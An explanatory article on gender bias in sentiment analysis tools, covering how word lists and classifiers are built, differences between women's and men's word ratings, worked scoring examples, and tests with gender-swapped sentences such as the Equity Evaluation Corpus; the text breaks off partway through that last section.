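# Gender bias in sentiment analysis and its effect on measured emotional valence

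## How sentiment tools score text, and what gender bias in them means

Sentiment analysis software estimates how positive or negative a text is. Companies use it to track opinion about their products, and social scientists use it to study emotion in more posts, emails and speeches than anyone could read. Researchers have long used it to compare women and men. *Crowdsourcing a Word–Emotion Association Lexicon* (Mohammad and Turney, 2013) gives the study of how women and men write workplace and personal email as one purpose of its word list.

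If a tool gives women's posts an average score of 0.30 and men's posts 0.20, the gap may mean that women felt better or were more willing to write about it. The same 0.10 gap could also appear if both groups felt and expressed the same thing, but the tool scored the words women happened to use as more positive.

Something like the second case has happened with age. In *Two is better than one*, Czarnek and Stillwell (2022) ran two popular tools on the same set of nearly 5 million tweets by 3,573 people to test whether people express more positive feeling as they grow older. Both tools showed a rise until age 50. After 50, one tool showed a sharp drop, while the other showed a further rise until 65. The disagreement came mostly from words about politics. Anyone who had used only one of the tools would have drawn a confident conclusion about old age from it. Czarnek and Stillwell say that a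 tool may also work differently for men and women.

### Valence and three kinds of tool

Valence is how positive or negative a word, a text or a feeling is. *The NRC Valence, Arousal, and Dominance (NRC-VAD) Lexicon* (Mohammad, 2025) distinguishes it from arousal (excited or calm) and dominance (powerful or weak). Researchers usually measure a word's valence by asking people to rate it. On one widely used scale from 1 to 9, "happiness" and "vacation" are rated 8.5 and "rapist" is rated 1.3.

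A sentiment lexicon lists words, each with a valence score or an emotion label. A tool that uses a lexicon finds the listed words in a text and combines their scores. Anyone can open the list to see why a text got its score.

A sentiment classifier is a model trained on texts with known labels. In a simple version, training gives every word a weight, and the classifier adds up the weights of the words in a new text. The labels may come from human readers or from a shortcut. Czarnek and Stillwell describe a dataset in which tweets were labeled positive if they had a hashtag such as #great, and negative if they had one such as #terrible. Researchers then turned the result into a lexicon of about 54,000 single words, so classifiers and lexicons are not entirely separate kinds of tool. Gender bias can arise because any word can acquire a weight. If training texts containing "she" were labeled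 positive more often than those containing "he", "she" can end up with the higher weight, even though nobody judged either word to be positive.

The newest kind of tool is a general language model that a researcher asks for a rating. In *Using large language models to estimate features of multi-word expressions* (2024), researchers tested instructions for ChatGPT-4o against 13,914 existing human valence ratings of single words, chose the best instructions, and then had the model rate phrases. The rating depends on the model's training and the wording of the request, and there is no word list to inspect.

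### How people made the word lists

VADER (Valence Aware Dictionary for sEntiment Reasoning) is a free program for social media text. To build its lexicon, Hutto and Gilbert (2014) added emoticons, acronyms and slang to older word lists, then had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, rate more than 9,000 candidate terms. They kept a term if its average rating differed from zero and its ratings had a standard deviation below 2.5. The average rating was 1.9 for "good", 3.1 for "great" and −2.5 for "horrible".

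Hutto and Gilbert asked the workers to choose the score that they thought "most other people" would choose, and paid a bonus to those who came close to the group's average. Pilot tests had shown that this wording made the answers much more uniform without changing the averages much. But the list therefore records what raters think others would say about each word, so if most raters expect others to hold a gender stereotype, the scores will reflect it.

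LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count) is commercial software that psychologists use widely. According to Czarnek and Stillwell, the makers of the 2015 version built its lexicon by collecting emotion words from psychological questionnaires and a thesaurus, then asking a panel of expert judges to think of more. They put a word in a category when a majority of the judges agreed that it fit, and later removed words that rarely occurred in real texts. A word is either in the "positive emotion" category or not, with no degrees. Some entries are stems, so "happi*" covers "happiness" and "happier".

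The National Research Council Canada (NRC) publishes two lexicons that appear often in this field. For the NRC Emotion Lexicon, Mohammad and Turney had Mechanical Turk workers judge how positive and how negative each word was, and how strongly it was associated with each of eight emotions, such as joy and fear. They found that raters agreed much more when asked whether a word "is associated with" an emotion than when asked whether it evokes one. Mohammad (2020) explains in *Practical and Ethical Considerations in the Effective use of Emotion and Sentiment Lexicons* that the aim was to capture how speakers of the language perceive a word, not what the individual rater feels. Mohammad also warns that lexicons made by people carry those people's social and cultural biases.

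The NRC Valence, Arousal, and Dominance (VAD) Lexicon was built from comparisons instead of ratings. In *Obtaining Reliable Human Ratings of Valence, Arousal, and Dominance*, Mohammad showed people four words at a time and asked which was the most positive and which the least. Each word appeared in eight different sets of four, and at least six people judged each set, so each word received at least 48 judgments. A word's score is the share of times people chose it as most positive minus the share of times they chose it as least positive, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. "Love" scores 1.000 and "toxic" 0.008. When Mohammad randomly split the judgments in half and scored the words from each half, the two sets of valence scores correlated at 0.95. Of the 991 raters who answered questions about themselves, 63 percent were men, which would tilt the scores if men and women rate words differently.

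The table gives the sizes and scales. The exact count for VADER comes from sentibank's catalogue entry for the lexicon, *VADER*. The total for the NRC Emotion Lexicon comes from Mohammad's *NRC Word-Emotion Association Lexicon (aka EmoLex)*. The NRC lexicon's positive and negative counts and the LIWC figures come from Czarnek and Stillwell.

| Lexicon | Who judged the words | Scale | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
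| VADER (2014) | 10 online workers per word | −4 to +4 | 7,517 |
| LIWC (2015 version) | a panel of expert judges | in the category or not | 620 positive and 744 negative, among nearly 6,400 |
| NRC Emotion Lexicon | about 4 online workers per word | four steps, reduced to 0 or 1 | 14,182 words, 2,308 of them positive and 3,316 negative |
| NRC VAD, version 1 (2018) | 1,020 online workers in all, for valence | 0 to 1 | 20,007 |

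*NRC VAD Lexicon v2* (Mohammad, 2025) extended the VAD lexicon to more than 55,000 words and phrases. Its scores now run from −1 to 1, so a score of 0.5 means something different in the two versions.

Even carefully made lexicons score the same words differently. Mohammad compared the first VAD lexicon with an earlier one that used the 1-to-9 scale and found a correlation of 0.81 for valence across the 13,915 words they share. The square of that correlation is about 0.66, so roughly a third of the variation in one list's scores is not explained by the other's. Differences spread randomly across the vocabulary mostly cancel out in a large study, but they bias comparisons between groups when they cluster in words that one group uses more, as they did with political words in the study of age.

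### One sentence through VADER

VADER uses grammar rules as well as a word list. *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*, by Hutto, Klein and colleagues, is a version included in a popular language-processing toolkit, and it shows how VADER scores a sentence such as "Her speech was not very good!"

1. The program looks up each word. Only "good" is in the lexicon, at 1.9.
2. "Very" is on a separate list of words that strengthen what follows. It adds 0.293, which makes 2.193.
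3. "Not" stands within three words before "good", so the program multiplies by −0.74. The result is −1.623. Because the multiplier is smaller than 1 in size, "not good" comes out less negative than "good" is positive.
4. The exclamation mark pushes the total a further 0.292 away from zero, to −1.915. With several emotional words in the sentence, the program would have added up their values before this step.
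5. The program squeezes the total, x, into the range from −1 to 1:

score = x / √(x² + 15)

Here that is −1.915 / √(3.667 + 15), or −0.443. Without the "not", the same sentence would score 0.540.

Other rules cover capital letters and the word "but". A word in capitals gains 0.733 if the rest of the sentence is in ordinary type. "But" halves the value of everything before it and raises the value of everything after it by half. A tool that only counts words has no such rules. Because "good" is in LIWC's positive category, such a tool would find one positive word in six and no negative ones, and would score a complaint as mildly positive.

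"His speech was not very good!" also scores −0.443, because neither "her" nor "his" is in the lexicon and words outside it add nothing to the score. A tool of this kind can treat text about women and text about men differently only if its lexicon contains words for women or men, or words that people mostly use about one of them.

Because the last step squeezes the total, a biased word rating shifts the score more in neutral text than in emotional text. Suppose a lexicon rates "father" at 0 and "mother" at 0.5. In a sentence with no other emotional words, replacing "father" with "mother" raises the score from 0 to 0.128. In a sentence whose other words add up to 4, it raises the score from 0.718 to 0.758, a difference of 0.040, or about a third as much. Length also affects the score. One word rated 1.9 gives a score of 0.440, and five of them in one post give 0.926. If one group writes longer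 posts, its scores will lie further from zero even when its choice of words is no more emotional.

Many studies sort the scores into positive, neutral and negative, but the sources for VADER give different cutoffs. Hutto and Gilbert set them at −0.05 and +0.05. The program's documentation, in vaderSentiment's *About the Scoring*, gives −0.5 and +0.5 and describes these as the values used in the literature, so a misplaced decimal point seems the most likely explanation. The sentence about the speech, which scored −0.443, is negative under the paper's cutoffs and neutral under the documentation's. A group that tends to express its feelings mildly would have more of its texts classified as neutral under the wider band.

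VADER did well on ordinary measures of accuracy. Hutto and Gilbert compared its scores for some 4,200 tweets with the average judgment of 20 people and found a correlation of 0.881, compared with 0.888 for an individual human rater. But these figures are for all the tweets together, and a tool can reach them while doing noticeably worse on one group's tweets.

### The person in the text and the person who wrote it

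Mentioned gender is the gender of the person a text is about, and writer gender is the gender of the person who wrote or spoke it. "My sister is furious about the delay" and "My brother is furious about the delay" differ in mentioned gender, and neither reveals the writer's gender. If a woman and a man each post "I am furious about the delay", the posts differ only in writer gender.

A tool that receives only the text has to give those last two posts the same score, so bias by writer gender can arise only when the wording differs. Suppose two people have each just been through a breakup. One writes "I'm heartbroken", and the other writes "Haven't slept since Friday". A human reader who knows the situation recognises distress in both, but a lexicon-based tool finds an emotional word only in the first. If women more often write the first kind of sentence and men the second, the tool will measure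 more sadness in women even when both are equally sad. Trained classifiers and language models can also respond to clues about the writer, such as "as a mother", which makes the two kinds of gender less distinct.

Researchers who study writers often have to guess each writer's gender. A popular method is to infer it from the first name, but "Andrea" is a man's name in Italian and a woman's in English, German and Spanish (Stańczak and Augenstein, 2021, *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*). Wrong guesses usually shrink the measured gap between women and men. If the two groups are equally large and a share e of each is assigned to the other at random, the measured gap is (1 − 2e) times the gap with correct labels, so 10 percent wrong guesses reduce it by a fifth. Such methods also leave out people who are neither women nor men, as does most of the research that Stańczak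 and Augenstein reviewed.

### Three meanings of bias

Stańczak and Augenstein reviewed 304 papers and found that many used a definition of gender bias that covered only one of its forms. In research on sentiment analysis, "bias" has at least three meanings, and a tool can be biased in any one of these senses without being biased in the others.

Gender bias in a sentiment tool can mean that it scores equivalent sentences differently. The test for this compares a gender-swapped pair, two sentences that differ only in the gender of the person mentioned, such as a furious sister and a furious brother. The score difference is the tool's score for the female version minus its score for the male version. If the tool gives −0.60 for the sister and −0.50 for the brother, the score difference is −0.10. The test doesn't require knowing the correct score, because that score should be the same for both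 sentences. It covers only the gender of the person mentioned.

Bias can also mean different error rates by group. Suppose a tool labels 80 of 100 sad posts by women as sad, but only 60 of 100 sad posts by men. Measuring this difference requires correct labels, which come from readers, who may have gender stereotypes, or from the writers, who may not report their feelings fully. A tool can have unequal error rates even if it passes the test with swapped sentences. VADER gave the two sentences about the speech identical scores, but that result doesn't show how well it detects sadness in men's posts.

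Finally, people speak of bias when they see a gap in group averages, such as the 0.30 and 0.20 at the start. This is the weakest ground for the word, because the gap may be real. If each measured score is the valence that the text really expresses plus some error, then

measured gap = real gap + (average error on women's texts − average error on men's texts)

and one number on the left cannot settle the two on the right. A measured gap of 0.10 fits a real gap of 0.10 and an even-handed tool. It fits equally well with no real gap and a tool that scores women's texts 0.10 too high. By the same arithmetic, a study that finds no gap has not shown that the tool is fair, since a real gap and an error may have cancelled out. And even the real gap here is one in what people express. Women and men who feel the same may still differ in how much of it they put in writing, and no improvement in the scoring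 of text would remove that difference.

Unequal scores for equivalent sentences about women and men can change the measured gap between female and male writers, but only to the extent that the two groups differ in how often they mention women or men. Suppose a tool adds 0.10 to the score of every text that mentions a woman. If 30 percent of women's posts and 30 percent of men's posts mention one, both averages rise by 0.03 and the gap between them doesn't change. If the shares are 40 percent for women and 20 percent for men, the averages rise by 0.04 and 0.02, so the tool raises women's average by 0.02 relative to men's. That is a fifth of the 0.10 error that a test with swapped sentences would find.

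## How gendered associations enter word lists

When the tool is a lexicon, an error like the 0.10 in that example must come from the scores people gave the words or from words the list leaves out. This can happen unintentionally. Raters may find words associated with women more pleasant than words associated with men, women and men may rate the same word differently, and a list may contain more of the words that one group uses.

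### Feminine words score higher

People link many words with one gender even when the thing itself has none. *The Glasgow Norms* (Scott, Keitel and colleagues, 2018) mentions an earlier experiment in which "cigar" and "guitar" counted as masculine words and "flute" and "heaven" as feminine ones. In the 2018 study, 829 people at the University of Glasgow rated 5,553 English words on nine scales, including valence (1 to 9) and gender association (1 to 7, with higher numbers for more masculine words). Raters seem to agree closely about gender association, since these ratings correlate at 0.96 with an older set on the 336 words that appear in both.

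People tended to rate more feminine words as more positive. The correlation between masculinity and valence was −0.42, so gender association accounted for about 18 percent of the variation in valence. Given the spread of scores on each scale, a word rated one point more feminine on the 7-point gender scale was rated, on average, roughly 0.7 points higher on the 9-point valence scale. That is a large difference for a property that seems to have little to do with how pleasant a word is.

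The study's design may have inflated the figure. Each participant rated the same words on all nine scales, so someone who had just judged a word feminine could let that impression affect their valence rating. Also, 72 percent of the participants were women, who may like feminine words better than men do. Scott and colleagues publish one average per word across all raters, so readers can't tell from those averages whether the men alone would have produced the same pattern.

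Caliskan, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Bias in Word Embeddings*, avoided the first of these problems by taking gender association from text instead of from raters. A word embedding represents each word as a long list of numbers, computed from the words that appear near it in a large body of writing, so that words used in similar company get similar numbers. The team used two well-known sets of embeddings, GloVe and fastText, which their developers had trained on hundreds of billions of words from web pages. For every word, Caliskan and colleagues measured its similarity to eight female words (such as "she", "woman" and "daughter") and eight male ones ("he", "man", "son"), and then calculated

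female association = (mean similarity to the female words − mean similarity to the male words) / standard deviation of all 16 similarities

If a word's mean similarity is 0.30 to the female words and 0.26 to the male words, and the standard deviation is 0.05, its female association is 0.8, which by convention is a large effect. A negative value means the word is more similar to the male words.

They then compared these values with the human scores for nearly 19,700 words in the NRC VAD Lexicon. The table shows their correlations alongside those from Glasgow, with the Glasgow signs reversed so that a positive correlation always means higher scores for feminine words.

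| Source of the gender association | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe embeddings | 0.07 | −0.12 | −0.20 |
| fastText embeddings | 0.14 | −0.12 | −0.07 |
| Glasgow raters | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

The link with valence runs in the same direction in all three, but it is much weaker in the embeddings. It is somewhat stronger among words with an association of at least 0.8 in either direction, where the correlation is 0.17 in GloVe and 0.22 in fastText.

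One reason for the weak link is that web pages associate women with both favourable and hostile words. When Caliskan and colleagues grouped the 1,000 most frequent female-leaning words in GloVe by similarity, one group held words such as "beautiful", "charming" and "lovely", and others covered cooking, fashion and health. But two of the eleven groups consisted of sexual profanity and obscene material, and everyday words such as "girls" and "teen" fell into them. The male-leaning words included a group about war and violence ("battle", "kill", "terror") alongside groups about sport, engineering and large technology companies. Despite the hostile language among them, female-leaning words are still more positive on average, which Caliskan and colleagues connect with the "women are wonderful" effect, a tendency to hold more favourable stereotypes of women than of men.

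On arousal and dominance the two studies seem to contradict each other. In the embeddings, male-leaning words are the more arousing and dominant ones; in Glasgow, feminine words are, slightly. Most of the disagreement about dominance goes away once valence is taken into account. The Glasgow raters tended to give positive words high dominance scores (the two scales correlate at 0.68), so feminine words could pick up some dominance just from being more pleasant. A partial correlation removes this by asking how two quantities relate among words with the same value on a third. Writing f for femininity, d for dominance and v for valence, it is

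(r_fd − r_fv × r_dv) / √((1 − r_fv²)(1 − r_dv²))

With the Glasgow figures, this gives (0.09 − 0.42 × 0.68) / 0.665, or −0.29. The same calculation gives −0.27 for GloVe and −0.16 for fastText. So among equally pleasant words, the feminine ones tend to score lower on dominance in all three. For arousal, the Glasgow correlation shrinks almost to zero (−0.04).

Words that name women and men directly can also be rated differently. *The Impact of Context on Affective Norms* (Delatorre, Salguero and colleagues, 2019) lists the thirty highest-rated words in an earlier Spanish lexicon of 1,034 words. "Mother" is on the list, at 8.19 on a 9-point scale. "Father" is not, and the lowest score listed is 8.07, so the list doesn't show whether the gap between the two is trivial or large.

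The effect of gendered associations on a tool depends on which words its list includes. VADER's makers dropped words that raters found neutral, so most nouns for people and things have no effect on its scores. The NRC VAD Lexicon and psychologists' word norms, which are published average ratings for a set of words, also include ordinary nouns such as "hat" and "dress". If a tool averages the ratings of all the words in such a list that appear in a text, its score will reflect the text's subject as well as the writer's feelings.

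### Women and men rate the same words

*Norms of valence, arousal, and dominance for 13,915 English lemmas* (Warriner, Kuperman and Brysbaert, 2013) presents the largest English set of norms that separates its raters by gender. Mohammad compared the first VAD lexicon with this list, which uses a 1-to-9 scale. Lemmas are dictionary forms, so "sing" also stands for "sang" and "singing". Warriner and colleagues recruited workers on Mechanical Turk and asked them how they felt while reading each word, whereas the NRC questions ask what the word is associated with. This makes the list a good place to check whether women and men react differently to words.

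Men's and women's average valence ratings hardly differ, at 5.13 and 5.00. The correlation between their scores was 0.789, but chance lowered this figure because each word had only about 8 ratings from men and 13 from women. Warriner and colleagues report a reliability of 0.914 for valence, a measure of how closely two independent rounds of rating would agree. If that figure describes the full set of about 22 ratings per word, the men's averages have a reliability of about 0.80 and the women's about 0.87. Even if men and women agreed perfectly, their averages would then correlate at only √(0.80 × 0.87), or 0.83. Dividing 0.789 by 0.83 gives an underlying correlation of about 0.95. (If the 0.914 describes half the ratings instead, the result is about 0.87.) Splitting the raters by age or by education produced correlations of 0.818 and 0.831, so gender doesn't stand out much from these other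 divisions.

Warriner and colleagues also found fewer than 100 individual words that women and men rated differently at the 1 percent significance level, and they conclude that pooling the ratings is fine in most research. The count is weaker evidence than it looks. Chance alone should produce about 139 such results among 13,915 words, so the count doesn't show that any particular word divides the sexes. It doesn't rule out moderate differences either, because with 8 men and 13 women per word, the two averages would have to be about 2 points apart to reach significance. But chance doesn't explain why the words were mostly about sex, violence and other taboo subjects. Men tended to give higher valence to swear words, sexual terms and weapons, especially firearms.

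For such words, the score depends on the share of women among the raters. Suppose women give a sexual term an average of 3 and men give it 5. A panel with 37 percent women, the share among the NRC VAD raters who stated their gender, would produce a score of 4.26. A panel with 72 percent women, as in the Glasgow Norms, would produce 3.56. For a word on which women and men differ by only 0.4, the same change of panel would move the score by 0.14.

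### Close agreement and different extremes

A high correlation between women's and men's ratings means that they put words in nearly the same order, with similar relative distances between them. It says nothing about how far apart the words are. Suppose women's scores followed this rule exactly:

woman's score = 5 + 1.4 × (man's score − 5)

If women's scores lay 40 percent further from the neutral point than men's, a word that men rate at 3 would get 2.2 from women, and a word that men rate at 7 would get 7.8. The correlation between men's and women's scores would still be 1.

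In a Spanish study, Delatorre and colleagues asked 123 male and 83 female students to rate 1,034 words. Men's and women's valence scores correlated at 0.93, and their overall averages were almost the same. But women rated negative words lower and positive words higher than men did. The gap between the average negative and positive word was 3.82 points for women and 2.78 for men.

*Mexican Spanish adaptation for the Affective Norms for English Words (ANEW)* (Huerta-Chavez, Llamas-Alonso and Angulo-Chavira, 2025) reports ratings of 1,028 words from 561 women and 192 men. The correlation was again very high, at 0.94, but this time the men gave higher scores at both ends of the scale.

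| Norms | Correlation, women with men | All words: women / men | Negative words: women / men | Positive words: women / men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warriner and colleagues, English | 0.789 | 5.00 / 5.13 | not given | not given |
| Delatorre and colleagues, Spain | 0.93 | 4.67 / 4.60 | 3.09 / 3.51 | 6.91 / 6.29 |
| Huerta-Chavez and colleagues, Mexico | 0.94 | not given | 3.10 / 3.37 | 6.60 / 6.70 |

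Huerta-Chavez and colleagues suggest that men may treat emotions more categorically, while women see more nuance. Their valence averages don't support this. The gap between negative and positive words is 3.33 points for the men and 3.50 for the women, so the women separated them slightly more. The main difference is that the men gave higher ratings.

Women's ratings are also more polarised in other datasets. The English data show a version of this pattern, with women giving lower valence than men to the rarest words and higher valence to common ones, which produced a wider range. In *The Affective Norms for Polish Short Texts (ANPST) Database Properties*, Imbir (2017) had students in Poland rate 718 short texts instead of single words, and women's valence ratings were again more polarised than men's. Sentences are closer than isolated words to what sentiment tools score. Among the women,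 psychology students gave more polarised ratings than students of other subjects. Many norms come from students, so part of an apparent gender difference in one study could depend on which women and men took part.

The Spanish result needs particular care because Delatorre and colleagues asked their students to imagine each word in a scene of suspense. The earlier Spanish norms, collected without such a scene, showed no significant gender difference. But in Argentina, Huerta-Chavez and colleagues found that women rated positive words as more pleasant than men did, also without an imagined scene. Delatorre and colleagues say they can't tell whether the context matters for gender differences. Across these studies, a wider spread in women's ratings is fairly common, but its size varies too much between samples to treat it as a constant.

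The spread in women's ratings may mean that they feel more strongly about the words, or only that they are readier to use the ends of a scale. A single rating can't separate the two. The NRC VAD Lexicon avoids this problem because its raters only picked words from sets of four, so they couldn't favor extreme numbers. In those data, Mohammad found that two women gave the same answer 56.55 percent of the time, two men 56.88 percent, and a woman and a man 56.41 percent. Low percentages are expected, since a set of four often contains words that are nearly tied. Mixed pairs agreed almost as often as same-gender pairs, with a gap of less than half a percentage point. If women feel both pleasant and unpleasant words more intensely, though, this method would miss it.

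### One text, two sets of ratings

Two short posts can show what these differences do to a score:

- Post A: "Victory at last! So happy, in spite of the headache."
- Post B: "Headache, then jealousy. At least I got a hug."

Post A contains two clearly positive words ("victory" and "happy") and one negative word ("headache"). Post B contains two negative words and one positive word ("hug"). Suppose a simple tool gives each of these words the average score for its class, ignores the rest, and takes the mean. Post A then scores (6.91 + 6.91 + 3.09) / 3 = 5.64 with the Spanish women's ratings and (6.29 + 6.29 + 3.51) / 3 = 5.36 with the Spanish men's ratings.

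| Ratings used | Post A | Post B | Difference between the posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish women's | 5.64 | 4.36 | 1.27 |
| Spanish men's | 5.36 | 4.44 | 0.93 |
| Mexican women's | 5.43 | 4.27 | 1.17 |
| Mexican men's | 5.59 | 4.48 | 1.11 |

In the Spanish norms, women's ratings raise the cheerful post's score and lower the gloomy one's, widening the difference between them by over a third. In the Mexican norms, men's ratings raise both scores and barely change the difference. A correction based on one country's raters would therefore shift the cheerful post's score in the wrong direction if applied in the other country.

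Most tools apply one word list to everybody, so differences between female and male raters don't by themselves create a gap between female and male writers: identical posts get the same score. A gap appears if a researcher scores women's posts with women's ratings and men's posts with men's, which may sound fairer. A woman and a man who wrote the same words would then get different scores, and the researcher could easily report the difference between the raters as a difference between the writers. Separate ratings are reasonable for estimating how a text would strike particular kinds of reader, such as older women, which is a use Warriner and colleagues suggest for their data.

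### Words the list doesn't have

A list can also cover more of one group's vocabulary than another's. The effect depends on how the tool turns words into a score.

Some tools report the share of a text's words that are positive or negative. Missing words lower that share directly:

measured share = true share × proportion of emotional words that the list contains

Suppose women and men both use 5 emotional words in every 100, and a word list contains 80 percent of the ones women use but only 60 percent of the ones men use. A tool using that list will count 4 per 100 for women and 3 for men, so the women will wrongly appear a third more emotional.

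Other tools average the scores of the words they recognise and ignore the rest. The average stays about right as long as the missing words are no more positive or negative than the listed ones. If a list has "lovely" but not "gutted", however, the post "Gutted about the result, but the lads were lovely" will score as purely positive.

The way people choose words for a list can produce such gaps. Warriner and colleagues took most of their words from film and television subtitles and kept only those that at least 70 percent of the participants in an earlier study knew. This rule is sensible, since people can't rate words they don't know, but it favours the vocabulary of whichever group makes up more of the panel. If 60 percent of the participants were women, for example, a word that 95 percent of women and 40 percent of men knew would stay on the list, because 73 percent of all participants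 would know it. A word that 95 percent of men and 40 percent of women knew would be dropped, because only 62 percent would know it.

Word lists may cover one gender's writing better than the other's, but it is uncertain whether the difference is large enough to matter. Warriner and colleagues don't report how much of women's and men's writing their list covers, and neither do the papers presenting the Glasgow, Spanish and Mexican norms. Caliskan and colleagues found that 774 of the 1,000 most frequent words in GloVe lean male, meaning that they appear in similar contexts to words like "he" and "man". This doesn't show that lists built from common words favour men, because women write about men too, and a word can lean male without men using it more. A researcher with posts from both groups can check more directly by counting the share of each group's words that are on the list. Similar shares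 would be reassuring, though the missing words could still be the emotional ones.

### Using a list to measure attitudes to women

Gendered ratings cause a particular problem when researchers measure what people think of women. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether Reddit users write more warmly about female or male politicians. She collects comments about each group, averages the valence of the words, and compares the averages. One comment reads "She should stick to her family and her dress." Another reads "He will bring us victory in this war."

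The earlier Spanish norms that Delatorre and colleagues reproduce give valence ratings of 8.18 to "family", 6.32 to "dress", 7.93 to "victory" and 1.23 to "war". If a tool recognises only these words, a comment that sneers at a woman and mentions "family" and "dress" averages 7.25, while one that praises a man and mentions "victory" and "war" averages 4.58. A researcher relying on these scores would mistakenly conclude that the commenters like the woman better.

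Raters find family and clothes pleasant and war horrible. If commenters associate women with family and clothes and men with war, women's scores rise. A researcher who presents those scores as evidence of goodwill towards women is reasoning circularly, because the scores combine commenters' stereotypes about which subjects suit a woman with raters' stereotypes about which subjects are nice. A belief that women belong at home could raise the measured warmth towards them.

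A milder form of this objection applies to the study of word embeddings. Caliskan and colleagues found that words that appear near "she" and "woman" have higher human ratings. This is good evidence that web text and human raters share a pattern of associations. It can't show that the writers felt warmly towards women, because the ratings describe the surrounding words, not the opinions expressed with them. Caliskan and colleagues mostly make the more modest claim that women are more associated with pleasantness. The correlation doesn't establish that the "women are wonderful" effect explains this association.

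Slurs partly avoid the problem because they express hostility whatever the topic. But they are also among the words raters disagree on most. Warriner and colleagues found that ratings of swear words, taboo words and sexual terms varied unusually widely, which they attributed partly to differences between women and men. A list's score for an insult therefore depends on who rated it, even though insults are the words for which a study of attitudes to women most needs reliable scores.

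### Whether an accurate rating can be a bias

If people do find "mother" a pleasant word, a lexicon that rates it 8.19 is accurate, and there is a good case for leaving the rating alone, even though the association behind it may be regrettable. A lexicon is supposed to describe how speakers of a language respond to its words, and removing the gendered differences would make that description worse. Someone who used the altered list to predict how readers will react to an advertisement, or to choose pleasant words for a memory experiment, would get worse results.

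The opposing argument is that most people use sentiment tools to measure what a writer feels. "My mother is in the next room" and "My father is in the next room" both express no feeling, so a tool that scores the first one higher has misjudged the writer. This is a mistake even if the tool's word list is accurate, because the list rates the words "mother" and "father" rather than the feeling the writer expresses.

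Whether the rating is a bias depends on what a researcher wants to measure. The 8.19 is data about how readers react to the word, but it contains an error when used to estimate the mood of a person who mentions her mother. A single study can use the number in both ways.

A defender of the ratings could also reply that this kind of error isn't specific to gender. "Funeral" has a very low valence, but a funeral director may write about funerals because they are her job. Every word's rating mixes the feeling people express with the word and the feeling they have about the thing it names. Ratings also depend on context, so no single number could be right for a word in both a wedding and a horror film. When Delatorre's students imagined a scene of suspense, the rating of "dress" was 5.22, compared with 6.32 in the earlier norms, and the rating of "doll" was 4.75, compared with 6.24.

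Gendered associations in word ratings can bias comparisons between women and men, because the two groups are less likely to write equally often about gendered subjects than about subjects such as funerals. But the effect of any one word is small. In a post with 20 rated words, replacing a neutral word rated 5 with "mother", rated 8.19, raises the average by 0.16. If 30 percent of women's posts and 20 percent of men's contain such a replacement, the gap between the groups shifts by only 0.016 on the 9-point scale. A bias large enough to matter would require many words to shift scores in the same direction. The Glasgow correlation makes this possible, but the much weaker correlations from the embeddings make it less likely.

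## Testing classifiers with sentences that differ only in gender

Trained classifiers can treat words such as "she" and "my son" as clues to a text's sentiment. Researchers check for this by comparing the scores a classifier gives to sentences that differ only in gender. Most of the systems they have tested since 2018 are now out of date, but the tests show where this bias comes from and how easily a test for it can mislead.

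### How a classifier learns gender cues

The simplest source of bias is the labelled data. Bhaskaran and Bhallamudi (2019), in *Good Secretaries, Bad Truck Drivers?*, trained three classifiers on phrases from film reviews, each labelled 1 (positive) or 0 (negative). The average label was 0.599 for the 601 sentences with a female noun and 0.535 for the 1,182 with a male noun. Even if the critics just happened to like the films with female leads, a classifier that works from word counts will still tend to give the female nouns a higher weight.

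In logistic regression, a common classifier of this kind, the weights of the words add up to ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that the text is positive. If the gendered nouns were the only clue, the female ones would get a weight of ln(0.599 / 0.401), or 0.40, and the male ones ln(0.535 / 0.465), or 0.14. With no other informative words in the sentence, these weights give probabilities of 0.599 and 0.535, a difference of 0.064. If the other words add 3 to the total, the probabilities are 0.968 and 0.959, a difference of 0.009. As with VADER, a gendered word moves the score most when the rest of the sentence is neutral.

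Some of a classifier's weights reflect coincidences in its training data. Two of Bhaskaran and Bhallamudi's classifiers rated "secretary" among the most positive occupations because the training data included favourable reviews of the 2002 film *Secretary*.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018), in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, provide evidence that labelled data alone can produce gender bias. They trained a baseline system only on the words in labelled tweets, without a lexicon or any other text. It tended to score sentences about men higher for anger, fear and sadness, and sentences about women higher for valence. The bias was small. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap between the lowest and highest score differences between genders ranged from 0.09 to 0.2, depending on the emotion.

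Most classifiers also start from word embeddings, or from a language model already trained on a large body of text. This means they can learn gender associations for words that aren't in the labelled data. The labelled tweets may never mention a niece, but if "niece" has a similar embedding to "daughter" and "sister", whatever the classifier has learned about those words carries over.

*Investigating Gender Bias in BERT* (2020) tests this source more directly. BERT is a Google language model that represents each word as a list of numbers, which dep
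 on the surrounding sentence. A valence predictor built on these numbers scored the female version higher in 82 percent of pairs about joy, fear and sadness (946 of 1,155). The researchers then removed the part of the numbers that separates female words from male ones and retrained the predictor. The share fell to 51 percent, about what chance would give. The tendency to score female versions higher therefore depended on gender information in BERT's numbers, although these counts don't show how large the score differences were.

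Many of the systems that Kiritchenko and Mohammad tested used word scores from the NRC lexicons and similar lists as inputs, so gendered ratings in those lists could also bias the classifiers. Kiritchenko and Mohammad point out that the learning method can strengthen, hide or reverse a bias in the data.

### The Equity Evaluation Corpus

To compare many systems, Kiritchenko and Mohammad wrote the Equity Evaluation Corpus, a set of 8,640 short English sentences built from 11 templates. In four templates, a person feels an emotion, is made to feel it by a situation or by the writer, or makes the writer feel it ("My sister made me feel furious"). In three others, an emotion word describes a situation the person was in, events they talked about, or a conversation with them ("The conversation with my dad was hilarious"). The last four are neutral: the writer saw the person in the market or talked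 to them yesterday, or the person goes to a local school or has two children.

Sixty names and phrases can fill the slot for the person. Twenty are noun phrases in matching pairs, such as "this woman" and "this man" or "my aunt" and "my uncle". The other forty are first names, half of them female, chosen so that the corpus can also test for racial bias. Each of the first seven templates also has a slot for an emotion word, with 20 choices, five each for anger, fear, joy and sadness. That makes 7 × 60 × 20 = 8,400 emotional sentences. The other four templates have no emotion word and make 4 × 60 = 240 neutral sentences.

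For gender, each combination of template and emotion word gives 11 comparisons. Ten come from the pairs of noun phrases, and the eleventh compares the average score for the female names with the average for the male names. With 140 emotional combinations and 4 neutral ones, there are 144 × 11 = 1,584 comparisons per system.

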